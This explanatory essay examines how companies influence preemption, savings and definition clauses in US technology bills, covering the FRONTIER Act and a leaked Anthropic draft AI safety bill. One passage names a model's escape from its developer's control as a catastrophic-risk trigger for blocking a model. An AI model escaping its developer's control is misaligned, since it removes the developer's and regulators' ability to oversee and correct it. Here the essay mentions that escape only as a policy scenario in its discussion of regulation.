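# How Industry Shapes Preemption Clauses, Savings Clauses and Definitions in Technology Bills

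## How a technology bill gets its text

In the United States, companies and trade associations help to write many of the laws that regulate them. They send legislators research, comments and sometimes finished wording, and legislators' aides decide how much of it to keep. In a bill on technology, much of what a company stands to gain or lose sits in three kinds of clause, all of them short and technical. An invented bill on delivery drones might contain one of each:

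- A preemption clause is a provision in a federal law that cancels or bars state and local laws on a stated subject: "No State may enforce a law on the safety of delivery drones."
- A savings clause lists laws or powers that the act leaves untouched: "Nothing in this Act affects State laws on trespass."
- A definition fixes the meaning of a term that the rest of the act relies on, often with a coverage threshold, a number that decides whom the law binds: "'Drone operator' means a company that made more than 100,000 drone deliveries in the previous year."

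Suppose every safety duty in the drone bill falls on "drone operators", and the definition of that term excludes a company with 90,000 deliveries. The company owes none of those duties, but the preemption clause still bars states from regulating its safety. Only trespass law, which the savings clause preserves, still applies to it. A reader can see this only by reading the definition, the preemption clause and the savings clause together.

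Few people in Congress read the text of bills closely. In *The Origins of Legislation*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2015) quotes a congressional staffer: "Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text." Members and staff instead work from summaries written by the bill's sponsor, the Congressional Research Service or lobbyists, and Sitaraman points out that some of these aim to persuade. On the day of a vote, a member may see only a short note from the cloakroom, the party's office off the chamber floor. Even an accurate summary can omit a word that determines the scope of a preemption clause.

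### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which concerns the most powerful AI models, contains all three kinds of clause. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no later action as of September. The bill regulates "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has gross revenues above $50 million and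 has spent at least $1 billion on AI development; for a very large one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents, large developers must also publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must do all of this and retain a licensed outside verifier. In exchange, the bill bars states from adding certain obligations of their own. If Congress does not enact the bill before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

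### From idea to law

Anyone can write a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. Sitaraman counts eleven ways a first draft can originate. When the idea starts in a member's own office, an aide nearly always writes the draft, and in the House, where staffs are smaller, that aide often covers many unrelated subjects. Committee staff are more specialized. They work for the committee's chair or its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), and other committee members do not treat them as their own staff. Sometimes a federal agency or the White House writes the first draft.

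Lobbyists write first drafts too, sometimes of entire statutes, according to Shobe (2014), a law professor who interviewed committee staff and Congress's professional drafters. They told Shobe that lobbyists' part in drafting had grown considerably over twenty years. A well-known example is a 2013 House bill that widened the range of derivatives trades banks could make with public backing. Reporters obtained the wording that Citigroup lobbyists had offered to lawmakers. According to WAMC's *When Lobbyists Literally Write the Bill* (2013), a public radio report, 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations, and two paragraphs matched almost word for word, except that lawmakers had made two words plural.

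Sponsors of a large bill often release a discussion draft for comment before introducing the bill. When staff of both parties on a committee write a bill together, they may circulate a draft to outside groups and hear from them in panels, a practice that Sitaraman compares to the public comment period for agency rules. The FRONTIER Act went through a similar process. In the sponsors' press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters recalls supporting an "initial draft" so that the group could develop a better bill, and credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for their input. Peters does not mention companies, but this is weak evidence about whether they gave input, since sponsors choose whom to thank in a press release.

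Before a bill is introduced, its text usually goes to the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Each chamber has one, staffed by nonpartisan lawyers who turn instructions into statutory language for any office that asks. Using them is optional, but almost everybody does. One committee staffer told Shobe that both sides would accept a change from these lawyers "nine times out of ten", even in language they had already settled. The lawyers will talk to a lobbyist only with a member's aide in the room. The Senate office says it refrains from formulating policy. Its lawyers will ask whether a preemption clause is clear and fits existing law, but the office they are drafting for decides whether to preempt state laws.

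The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Trahan's office posted shows some signs of its drafting history. Its footers contain a file path with Obernolte's name and a time, 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the day before introduction. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other provisions refer to them by letter. One refers to the computing threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. The twelfth definition is "frontier model", and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The other stray letters match in the same way. Most likely an earlier version lettered its definitions and somebody renumbered them without correcting the references. The error is harmless and easy to fix.

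After a House bill is introduced, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan officer. *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, a study of Congress's permanent staff, lists resolving questions about referral among the jobs of the parliamentarian's office. Referral also affects a bill's wording, because drafters sometimes contort a provision to keep a subject within their own committee's jurisdiction or to give power to an agency that the committee oversees.

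Most bills never get past this stage. If the chair takes one up, the committee holds a markup, the session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. The chair's staff have the most influence here because they prepare the starting text, which may be a substitute amendment that replaces the whole bill. Members' personal aides write the competing amendments, sometimes with outside help, and legislative counsel put them into legislative form. Members can add new wording at markup with very little notice.

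When a bill reaches the floor, party leaders and their aides take over the drafting. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, usually decides which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, most bills need sixty votes to end debate, so a handful of senators can bargain over a clause. Bressman and Gluck, in the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), describe leadership staff as putting the deal ahead of policy or clarity when they draft.

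The two chambers must then pass identical text. They either appoint a conference committee or send amendments back and forth until they agree. Staff for the committee chairs and party leaders negotiate the wording. If there is a conference, members vote on its report as a whole and cannot amend it. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. Agencies comment at every stage. In a later study, Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff who work on legislation and found that they were deeply involved in drafting and reviewing statutory text before enactment, and that Congress often relied on their expertise.

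Wording from a failed bill can reappear in later bills. Everyone Shobe interviewed in Congress agreed that drafters almost never write a bill from scratch and instead search earlier bills for structure and definitions to reuse. Sitaraman found a stand-alone education bill by Senator Al Franken almost word for word inside a much larger Democratic draft of 2013. A company can therefore benefit from a favorable definition even in a bill with no chance of passing, because the next drafter may copy it.

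### State legislatures

State bills follow much the same sequence, passing through committee, floor and a second chamber (except in Nebraska, which has only one). But most state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and Texas holds its regular session for 140 days every second year. Many legislators have few aides and none who specialize in technology, so a finished text from outside saves them a larger share of the work. Central drafting offices do much of the writing, and in some states they must approve a bill before a member can introduce it.

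Outside drafting is also more organized at the state level. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, writes statutes for every state to adopt, and private groups circulate model bills for legislators to introduce. California is unusually open about the practice. It calls the legislator who carries a bill the "author" and the outside organization that proposed it the "sponsor", and committee analyses commonly name the sponsor. A preemption clause in a state law reaches less far than one in a federal law, because it can override city and county rules but not the laws of another state or of Congress.

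### What drafters told researchers

Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee for *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*. They found that the process varied from bill to bill and that "staffers, lobbyists, and professional drafters write laws rather than elected representatives". The staff knew the rules judges use to interpret statutes but did not apply them systematically, and they cared more about reaching agreement and passing a bill than about clear wording. The study covered only one Senate committee, which had many lawyers, so its findings may not apply to other committees.

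For their broader study, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman asked 137 congressional staffers the same 171 questions orally over five months in 2011 and 2012. Nearly all were lawyers with drafting duties. They came from both chambers and 26 committees, and 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 in nonpartisan posts. Gluck and Bressman estimate that Congress had about 650 such lawyers, so they reached roughly a fifth. The participants were volunteers who were older and had attended higher-ranked law schools than a comparison group, so Gluck and Bressman mostly report raw percentages.

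The Judiciary staff generally told Nourse and Schacter that lobbyists supplied valuable information and that safeguards could deal with the risks. Committee staff told Shobe much the same a decade later. They said they treated a lobbyist's draft as a starting point and almost always passed it on to legislative counsel, and that a lobbyist caught misleading them would lose the reputation their job depends on. Legislative counsel thought lobbyists were mediocre at writing statutory language but often better than members' own aides at explaining what they wanted.

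Staff who take outside text have an interest in believing that they handle it well, so it is not surprising that they say they do. Sitaraman makes a similar point about Gluck and Bressman's survey, in which legislative counsel had reason to inflate their own role and committee staff had reason not to criticize. The safeguard these staff describe also doesn't check for influence. When a company knows exactly which state laws it wants gone and a neutral professional tidies the wording, the result is a clearer clause that does what the company wanted, even if nobody misled a staffer.

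The survey's findings on preemption are more surprising. Judges have traditionally applied a presumption against preemption, reading an unclear federal statute so as to leave state law standing. Gluck and Bressman asked about this rule and a related one on federal intrusion into state functions. About 80% of the drafters knew at least one of the two by name, and of those, 65% said it played a role when they drafted. Some said it prompted a debate about whether Washington should be acting at all; 19% of the whole group said it pushed them to write more precisely. But most did not know which way the rule cut. Sixty percent thought it pointed in no particular direction, 12% expected courts to resolve an unclear clause for federal law, and only 6% gave the answer that matched what courts usually did. (The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule: in a 2016 case on Puerto Rico's debts it declined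 to apply the presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.)

A vague preemption clause is poor evidence of what its drafters intended, and a court may well read it in a way that most of them did not foresee. Most did not mean to leave the question to regulators either. When asked which gaps in a statute agencies should fill, 55% of drafters said Congress should settle preemption itself, while nearly all were willing to leave the details of implementation to agencies.

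Gluck and Bressman did not ask about definitions, but 46 of their 137 respondents brought up the definitions sections of bills, 70 times in all, as the place where drafters settle what a statute's words mean. Only 15% said they often or always consulted a dictionary.

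## Why legislators accept text from companies

Political scientists explain lobbying as exchange, persuasion or subsidy, and each suggests a reason an aide might paste a company's definition into a bill. Under exchange, the aide may be repaying a campaign donor. Under persuasion, the aide may have heard the company's case and found it convincing. Under subsidy, the aide may have agreed with the company all along and used its text to save a week of work.

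There is little evidence for the exchange account, in which interest groups trade campaign money for votes. Nobody can enforce such a deal, since a legislator can take the check and vote the other way. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites a careful study of the farm bills of 1985 and 1990, which found that farm groups' political action committees (PACs, the funds through which groups give to candidates) bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 and $130. That would mean legislators sold their votes for very little. PACs also give most to legislators who already agree with them, and congressional offices give access to think tanks and charities that have no PAC.

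Lobbyists talk mainly to their strong supporters, according to a classic 1963 study of trade policy by Bauer, Pool and Dexter, and later studies have largely confirmed the pattern. The persuasion account does not explain this. In that account, lobbyists know things that legislators do not, such as how voters in a district feel or what a policy would do, and they choose what to reveal. If that were most of lobbying, they would spend their time on undecided legislators. Persuasion also does not explain how much lobbyists produce. Legislators can decide how to vote from party reports, colleagues' advice and their own polls, so they do not need a lobbyist's forty-page analysis for that, let alone a draft amendment.

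### The subsidy model

Hall, a political scientist, and Deardorff, an economist, start from the premise that congressional offices have little time. To influence a bill, a legislator has to write proposals, bargain and build coalitions, which takes far more effort than voting. Staff and information are scarce, and every legislator cares about several policies at once, some more than others. Lobbyists specialize in a few issues, so they can easily provide what the office lacks: policy analysis, political intelligence such as a count of likely votes, and labor such as writing a speech. In the model, this help doesn't change the legislator's goals, only how much progress the office can make toward them in the time it has.

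A legislator's office might have 100 staff hours to divide between two goals it weighs equally, an AI bill and a bill on rural clinics. A unit of progress takes 10 hours on the AI bill and 5 hours on the clinics bill, so the office could achieve 10 units by working only on AI or 20 by working only on clinics. The line between those extremes is the office's budget line, and every point on it uses exactly 100 hours. Weighing the goals equally means here that the office values the product of the units it achieves on each. That product is highest when the office splits its hours evenly, achieving 5 units on AI and 10 on clinics.

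Now a company that wants the AI bill offers free drafting, which halves the time the office needs for each unit of AI progress to 5 hours. The AI end of the budget line moves from 10 units to 20, while the clinics end stays at 20. The office still splits its hours evenly and now achieves 10 units on each goal, so its AI progress has doubled without any change in what it wants.

Hall and Deardorff liken this kind of help to a matching grant, because the office benefits only to the extent that it puts in hours of its own. A lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment or bargain with other members, so an aide has to work alongside. A simple grant, such as material for a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, frees up time for anything. In the example the company matches the office's 50 hours on the AI bill with 50 of its own. Had it lent the office 50 hours of general help, the office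 would have spread them over both goals:

| Help from the company | Progress on AI bill | Progress on clinics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| 50 hours for any purpose | 7.5 | 15 |
| Free drafting on the AI bill (50 hours) | 10 | 10 |

The office would prefer general help, which gives it a product of 112.5 instead of 100, but the company gets a third more progress on its bill from free drafting. This is one reason to expect lobbyists to offer draft clauses rather than interns.

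The clinics keep their 10 units only because of how the office in the example values the two goals. An office that saw them as closer substitutes would shift hours to whichever had become easier to advance. If it valued the sum of the square roots of its achievements, for instance, the same free drafting would raise AI progress from 3⅓ to 10 units and cut progress on clinics from 13⅓ to 10. Hall and Deardorff describe a legislator who likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment and tells an assistant to drop everything else and work on it, so some issue far down the list of priorities gets no attention.

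"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" predicts that lobbyists will go to allies, the legislators who share their group's objective on an issue, and most of all to the strongest allies, because the same help produces more there. If free drafting doubles what an office gets done per hour, an office that spends 80 of its 100 hours on an AI bill goes from 8 units of work to 16, while one that spends 10 hours goes from 1 to 2. Lobbyists will leave opponents alone and seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. Among equally keen allies, they will choose the most productive, such as committee chairs and party leaders, whose professional staff and control of the agenda let them get more done per hour. Allies who receive help will work harder on the issue, but lobbying other legislators will not make them more active. Groups with no money or votes to offer will also get access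 to legislators who share their aims, and their help will have the same effect.

The model also avoids some problems with the other accounts. There is no bargain to enforce, because each legislator is working only for goals they already had. A lobbyist who shares the legislator's objective has no reason to mislead, and legislators have good reason to ask such lobbyists for help. This fits what committee staff told Shobe, that a lobbyist's draft is a useful starting point. Hall and Deardorff think legislators are sincere when they say that lobbyists just help them do their jobs. They worry about which goals get the help. Business groups can afford far more lobbying than others, so legislators' offices shift their effort towards the subjects that business cares about, and "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised".

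### Evidence for and against

Hall and Deardorff built their model to explain the known tendency of lobbyists to lobby legislators who already agree with them, and their article contains no new data. The model's good fit with that pattern is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

A 2014 study by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez comes closer to testing the subsidy model. He examined model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly conservative state legislators draft bills together. Legislators were more likely to rely on ALEC's text when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathized with business. These are the two conditions the subsidy model requires. The study doesn't show what those legislators would have done without ALEC, and some might have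 written much the same bill with a larger staff.

Several studies fit less well because they found groups lobbying undecided legislators as well as allies. Hall and Deardorff allow for this when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote will decide the matter, and the outcome is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon because so much of a bill takes shape in committee or behind the scenes. Their reasoning is plausible for definitions and savings clauses, which rarely get a vote of their own.

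In another 2014 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi questioned the assumption that lobbyists are specialists. They showed that when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists with ties to them tended to switch to those committees' subjects. Clients of these lobbyists seem to pay for access more than for expertise. The study also found some experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did.

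Campaign money may still play a part. Hall and Deardorff suggest that a contribution signals shared goals or gets a phone call returned, and that the lobbyist then uses the call to offer help instead of asking for a favor. Their model takes legislators' goals as given and does not cover money that helps decide who wins a seat. An industry that helps elect its allies has more offices to subsidize later.

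Lobbyists can keep supplying legislators with free work after a bill becomes law. In a 2008 article on how Congress oversees agencies, Hall and Miler argue that individual legislators have little capacity to challenge an agency's decision and weak incentives to try, and that lobbyists subsidize those who do. A company can therefore help an allied legislator fight over a definition both in the bill and when an agency applies it.

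### When the free text is tilted

A company and a legislator who both want a federal law on AI safety may still want different wording because they disagree about which state laws it should override. Hall and Deardorff leave this case for later work. They note at the end of their article that "purposes can diverge at softer angles" in the particulars of lawmaking, and that lobbyists may then have reason to mislead. The extension that follows is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

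Suppose a legislator's office needs a preemption clause. Its staff could write one in 6 hours that would be worth 10 to the legislator. A company's draft takes 1 hour to read and paste in, but it is worth only 8 because it favors the company. If an hour of staff time is worth 1 in other uses, the net value of the office's own text is 10 − 6 = 4 and that of the company's is 8 − 1 = 7. It is therefore sensible for the office to take the company's text, even if it knows the text is tilted.

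An office will accept a company's tilted draft if it loses less from the tilt than it gains from the saved work. In this example the draft saves 5 hours, so the office would have preferred any draft worth more than 5 to writing its own, and the company could have tilted its text much further. How far it can go depends on how busy the staff are. On a well-staffed committee, an hour might be worth only 0.2. After subtracting staff time, the committee's own text is then worth 8.8 and the company's 7.8, so staff write the clause themselves. The two options are equal when an hour is worth 0.4. This would help explain why legislators with few staff rely on model bills, and it suggests that those bills can also be further from what the legislators would have written.

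Correcting the draft is often better than either option. If one more hour is enough to remove the bias, the corrected text is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Committee staff say they do roughly this, but it works only if someone can find the bias, and an aide may never have read the state laws that a preemption clause would cancel. Competing drafts also help. If another group offers a draft worth 9 that also takes an hour to use, the company's version loses. When only one industry follows a clause closely, there may be no competing draft.

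Companies and trade groups give legislators figures as well as clauses, and a legislator's office can either use them or do the work itself. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a federal override of state AI laws would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is projected extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI, and that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. To check the figure, an aide would need to model how fast businesses would adopt AI with and without state laws, which takes far longer than copying it into a speech.

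State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, by Wagener's count, and 131 became law. A legislator who quotes only the larger number makes the patchwork of state rules sound almost nine times as large as what states passed that year. Such figures are most useful to members who already favor preemption and need arguments for it. CCIA has been less successful with other officials. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it.

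### Quiet politics

A rival draft is much more likely to appear when the public is paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper makes this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan handled rules on corporate takeovers. Most voters do not care about these rules, and managers generally got the ones they wanted. Culpepper argues that on such issues politicians and journalists defer to business expertise, and that much of the rule-making happens in informal groups where companies are well represented. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and companies lose some of their advantage.

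Hall and Deardorff expect that when a public campaign makes voters care about an issue, legislators who already support the cause will work harder on it, opponents will become less active so that voters cannot blame them, and some undecided legislators will switch sides.

Culpepper's cases concern company law in four countries other than the United States, so applying them to a technology bill in Congress is an inference. But they seem to fit technical clauses well. AI safety is now a prominent issue, and a legislator who opposed it outright would draw criticism. The wording of a clause on state law can still get little attention, because few voters will see it and fewer could say which state laws it cancels.

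### The draft bill from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating a confidential AI safety bill on Capitol Hill when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Other companies had also been giving Congress proposals. As Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders and while the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act was circulating. Anthropic had also published a policy proposal in June, the Advanced AI Framework, but the text Politico published was a bill.

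Anthropic says that Congress asked for its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said in a statement that federal policymakers wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company shared the text with a small number of offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino did not name the offices in the statement, so the account of the request rests on the company's word. Such a request would fit the subsidy model, in which sympathetic offices that are short of time look for help.

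Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to hold a license, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and would bar Commerce from ever setting standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objects because he expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

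The draft would also make it hard for the government to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Mowshowitz objected that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue the case afterwards.

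Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. Cimino said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The numbers do match, but California's SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft also uses them to set the level of harm below which Commerce could not get a model blocked. An aide who recognized the figures from an existing statute might well have accepted them without scrutiny.

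The draft would preempt state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not state child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim found this mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act, except that Anthropic's text would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics objected more strongly to the preemption because the draft left little room for stronger federal rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, said that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

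The clause was also broader than the company's public position. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June that state AI rules should stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own framework. In October Cimino still said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough". Cimino promised to rewrite it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. Cimino added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation.

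There are at least two explanations for the draft's tilt. Anthropic may have used a safety bill that some offices wanted to get terms that suited it, as the preemption clause would suggest, or its staff may have written what they thought Congress could pass. Parts of the draft don't fit a purely self-serving motive. Hashim, though very critical, credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. For an office deciding whether to use the text, the clause would have had the same effect whatever the company's motive. Publicity made a large difference, because within days of the leak, lawyers and advocates had gone through the draft clause by clause, at no cost to any congressional office, and the company had agreed to change it.

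Anthropic's description of the document also changed. In October a spokesperson, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), called it a bill that represented the framework's proposals. On December 7 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as something short of a formal bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language, that the team had exceeded its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption wording was too broad. He said that the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months. He also said that he had not read the text. If the staffer whom Sitaraman quotes is right about how members of Congress work,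 the clause could have gone from a company's policy team into federal law without Amodei or most of the people voting on it reading it.

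## How to read a preemption clause

Congress can cancel state laws because the Constitution's supremacy clause puts federal law above state law. Courts distinguish three kinds of preemption:

- Express preemption happens when Congress writes a clause saying what states may not do, like the one in the invented drone bill.
- Field preemption needs no such clause. Federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough that courts conclude it leaves the states no room. A state may turn down a nuclear power plant because it would cost too much, for example, but it may not set its own radiation safety standards.
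- Conflict preemption needs no clause either. A state law gives way if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

A state law that falls outside a bill's preemption clause may still be preempted by conflict if it gets in the way of the rest of the act. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash sued because her car had no airbag. The federal safety standard of the time let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held that the statute's express preemption clause did not block the suit, but the driver lost because a duty to install airbags would have obstructed the federal policy of gradually introducing a mix of restraints.

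An express clause can set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from adding to or going beyond the federal rule, while a floor lets stricter state laws stand. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, recommends the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because states can adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. For new cars, however, the act sets a ceiling, though California can apply for an exception. The think tank distinguishes both from a moratorium, which pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard in its place. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

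### Six questions

The reach of an express clause depends on a handful of words. A reader can check them with six questions:

1. What may states no longer do?
2. How closely must a state law be linked to the subject before the clause cancels it?
3. What is the subject?
4. Whom does the clause protect?
5. How long does it last?
6. What federal duty replaces the state laws it cancels?

The answer to question 1 is in the verb. "Adopt" stops a state from passing new laws. "Enforce" also disables laws already on the books, and "continue in effect" removes any doubt about them. The nouns after the verb determine whether the clause also stops lawsuits for damages. In a 2002 case about a boat propeller, the Supreme Court held that a bar on any state "law or regulation" did not block an injury suit. In a 2008 case about a medical device, it held that a bar on state "requirements" did block one.

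The connecting words answer question 2, and they can change the result more than any others. The standard example is *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an air carrier. In the late 1980s the states' attorneys general agreed on guidelines for airline advertising, which included disclosing restrictions and surcharges on advertised fares. They planned to enforce the guidelines through general state laws against deceptive business practices, which did not mention airlines.

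The Supreme Court ruled for the airlines by five votes to three. It read "relating to" as covering any state law with "a connection with or reference to" fares, a test it had used for pension plans, and it rejected the argument that the clause reached only laws aimed at airlines. The Court said that some state laws might affect fares in too "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" a way to be preempted, and that it was not striking down laws against gambling or prostitution as applied to airlines. But a clause that Congress wrote to stop states from undoing deregulation had also protected airlines from state consumer law. The federal Transportation Department could still act against deceptive fare advertising, but it was not required to.

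Narrower wording gives companies less protection from state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares several phrasings. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court can apply it by reading the text of the state law. "Specifically regulating", used in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, covers fewer state laws than "relating to", but Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

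It is harder to say whether "with respect to" broadens or narrows a clause. In 2013 the Court treated it as a limit. A towing company had sold a man's car while he was in the hospital, and a federal clause protected trucking companies from state laws related to their services "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court held that storing and selling the car was not transportation, so the man could sue. Five years later, in a bankruptcy case, the Court said that the similar word "respecting" generally has a broadening effect.

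Questions 3 to 6 show what companies and the public would each get from the bill. Bullock's standard for a fair exchange is one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on auditing, disclosure and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Under section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" any law, regulation, order or "other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" with respect to a "Covered Subject Area". Section 9(a) lists three such areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Section 9(c) lists the state powers that the Act preserves.

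Section 9(a) covers a fairly narrow subject. A state could not make developers publish their safety procedures, hire an auditor or hold a state certificate before releasing a model, where the rule concerns catastrophic risk. But the list does not include plain prohibitions. A state law that forbade the release of a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon would require no disclosure, audit or report, so it seems to fall outside the section. State laws protecting whistleblowers also seem to fall outside it, since the bill covers disclosure "by a developer", not by its employees. These laws matter more now, because the July bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a web forum post, calls the draft's "best-thought-out provision".

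Section 9(b) does not use the phrase "relating to", but section 9(a) uses it and similar phrases repeatedly. One item covers any disclosure about a model's characteristics or training that "relates to" assessing or mitigating catastrophic risk. Another covers the reporting of events that "bear on" a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. A company could cite *Morales* for a broad reading of these phrases, so a reader should check for them in the definitions a preemption clause relies on, as well as in the clause itself.

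#### What "new" means

The bill does not explain what makes "new substantive obligations" new. They could be obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, or obligations that go beyond the bill's own, whenever the state created them.

The meaning of "new" matters for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. If "new" means later, all three survive. A developer would report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, as the bill requires, and would still report it to the states. California, New York and Illinois could not add to their laws, and the other 47 states could not copy them. If "new" means additional, Illinois could not require an audit that the federal law does not. A state could perhaps keep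 a duty identical to the federal one and attach its own penalty, arguing that this creates no new substantive obligation.

The wording somewhat supports the reading that spares existing laws. "New" usually refers to time, and the sponsors dropped the words "continue in effect", which they had used in June. The word "enforce" is only weak evidence that the ban covers existing laws, because it would still apply to laws that a state passed later in defiance of the ban.

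The stronger evidence that the clause cancels existing state laws is outside its text. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office says that the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. A clause that spared all existing laws would not affect any of them. The sponsors probably meant to cancel these laws, but a judge who gives priority to the text may put little weight on a summary, and California would have a respectable argument for continuing to enforce its law. Congress could settle the matter with a few words, either "in addition to those imposed by this Act" or "after the date of enactment", but otherwise the courts will have to decide.

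#### Who is regulated and who is shielded

The bill imposes duties on frontier developers, the companies above the 10^26 threshold. Its preemption clause protects "artificial intelligence developers", which section 9(d) defines as anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless they are solely a deployer. A start-up that trains a model with a thousandth of the threshold computing power is an artificial intelligence developer but not a frontier developer. On a literal reading, it would have no duties under the bill, and states could not impose new duties on it in the three covered areas.

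A defender of the bill can answer that the definition of "catastrophic risk" closes this gap. Under section 2, a catastrophic risk arises only from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. A state law requiring the start-up to publish its safety tests would therefore not concern "catastrophic risks" as the bill defines them, and section 9(b) would not apply to it. The headings in section 9(a) also use the term "Frontier AI".

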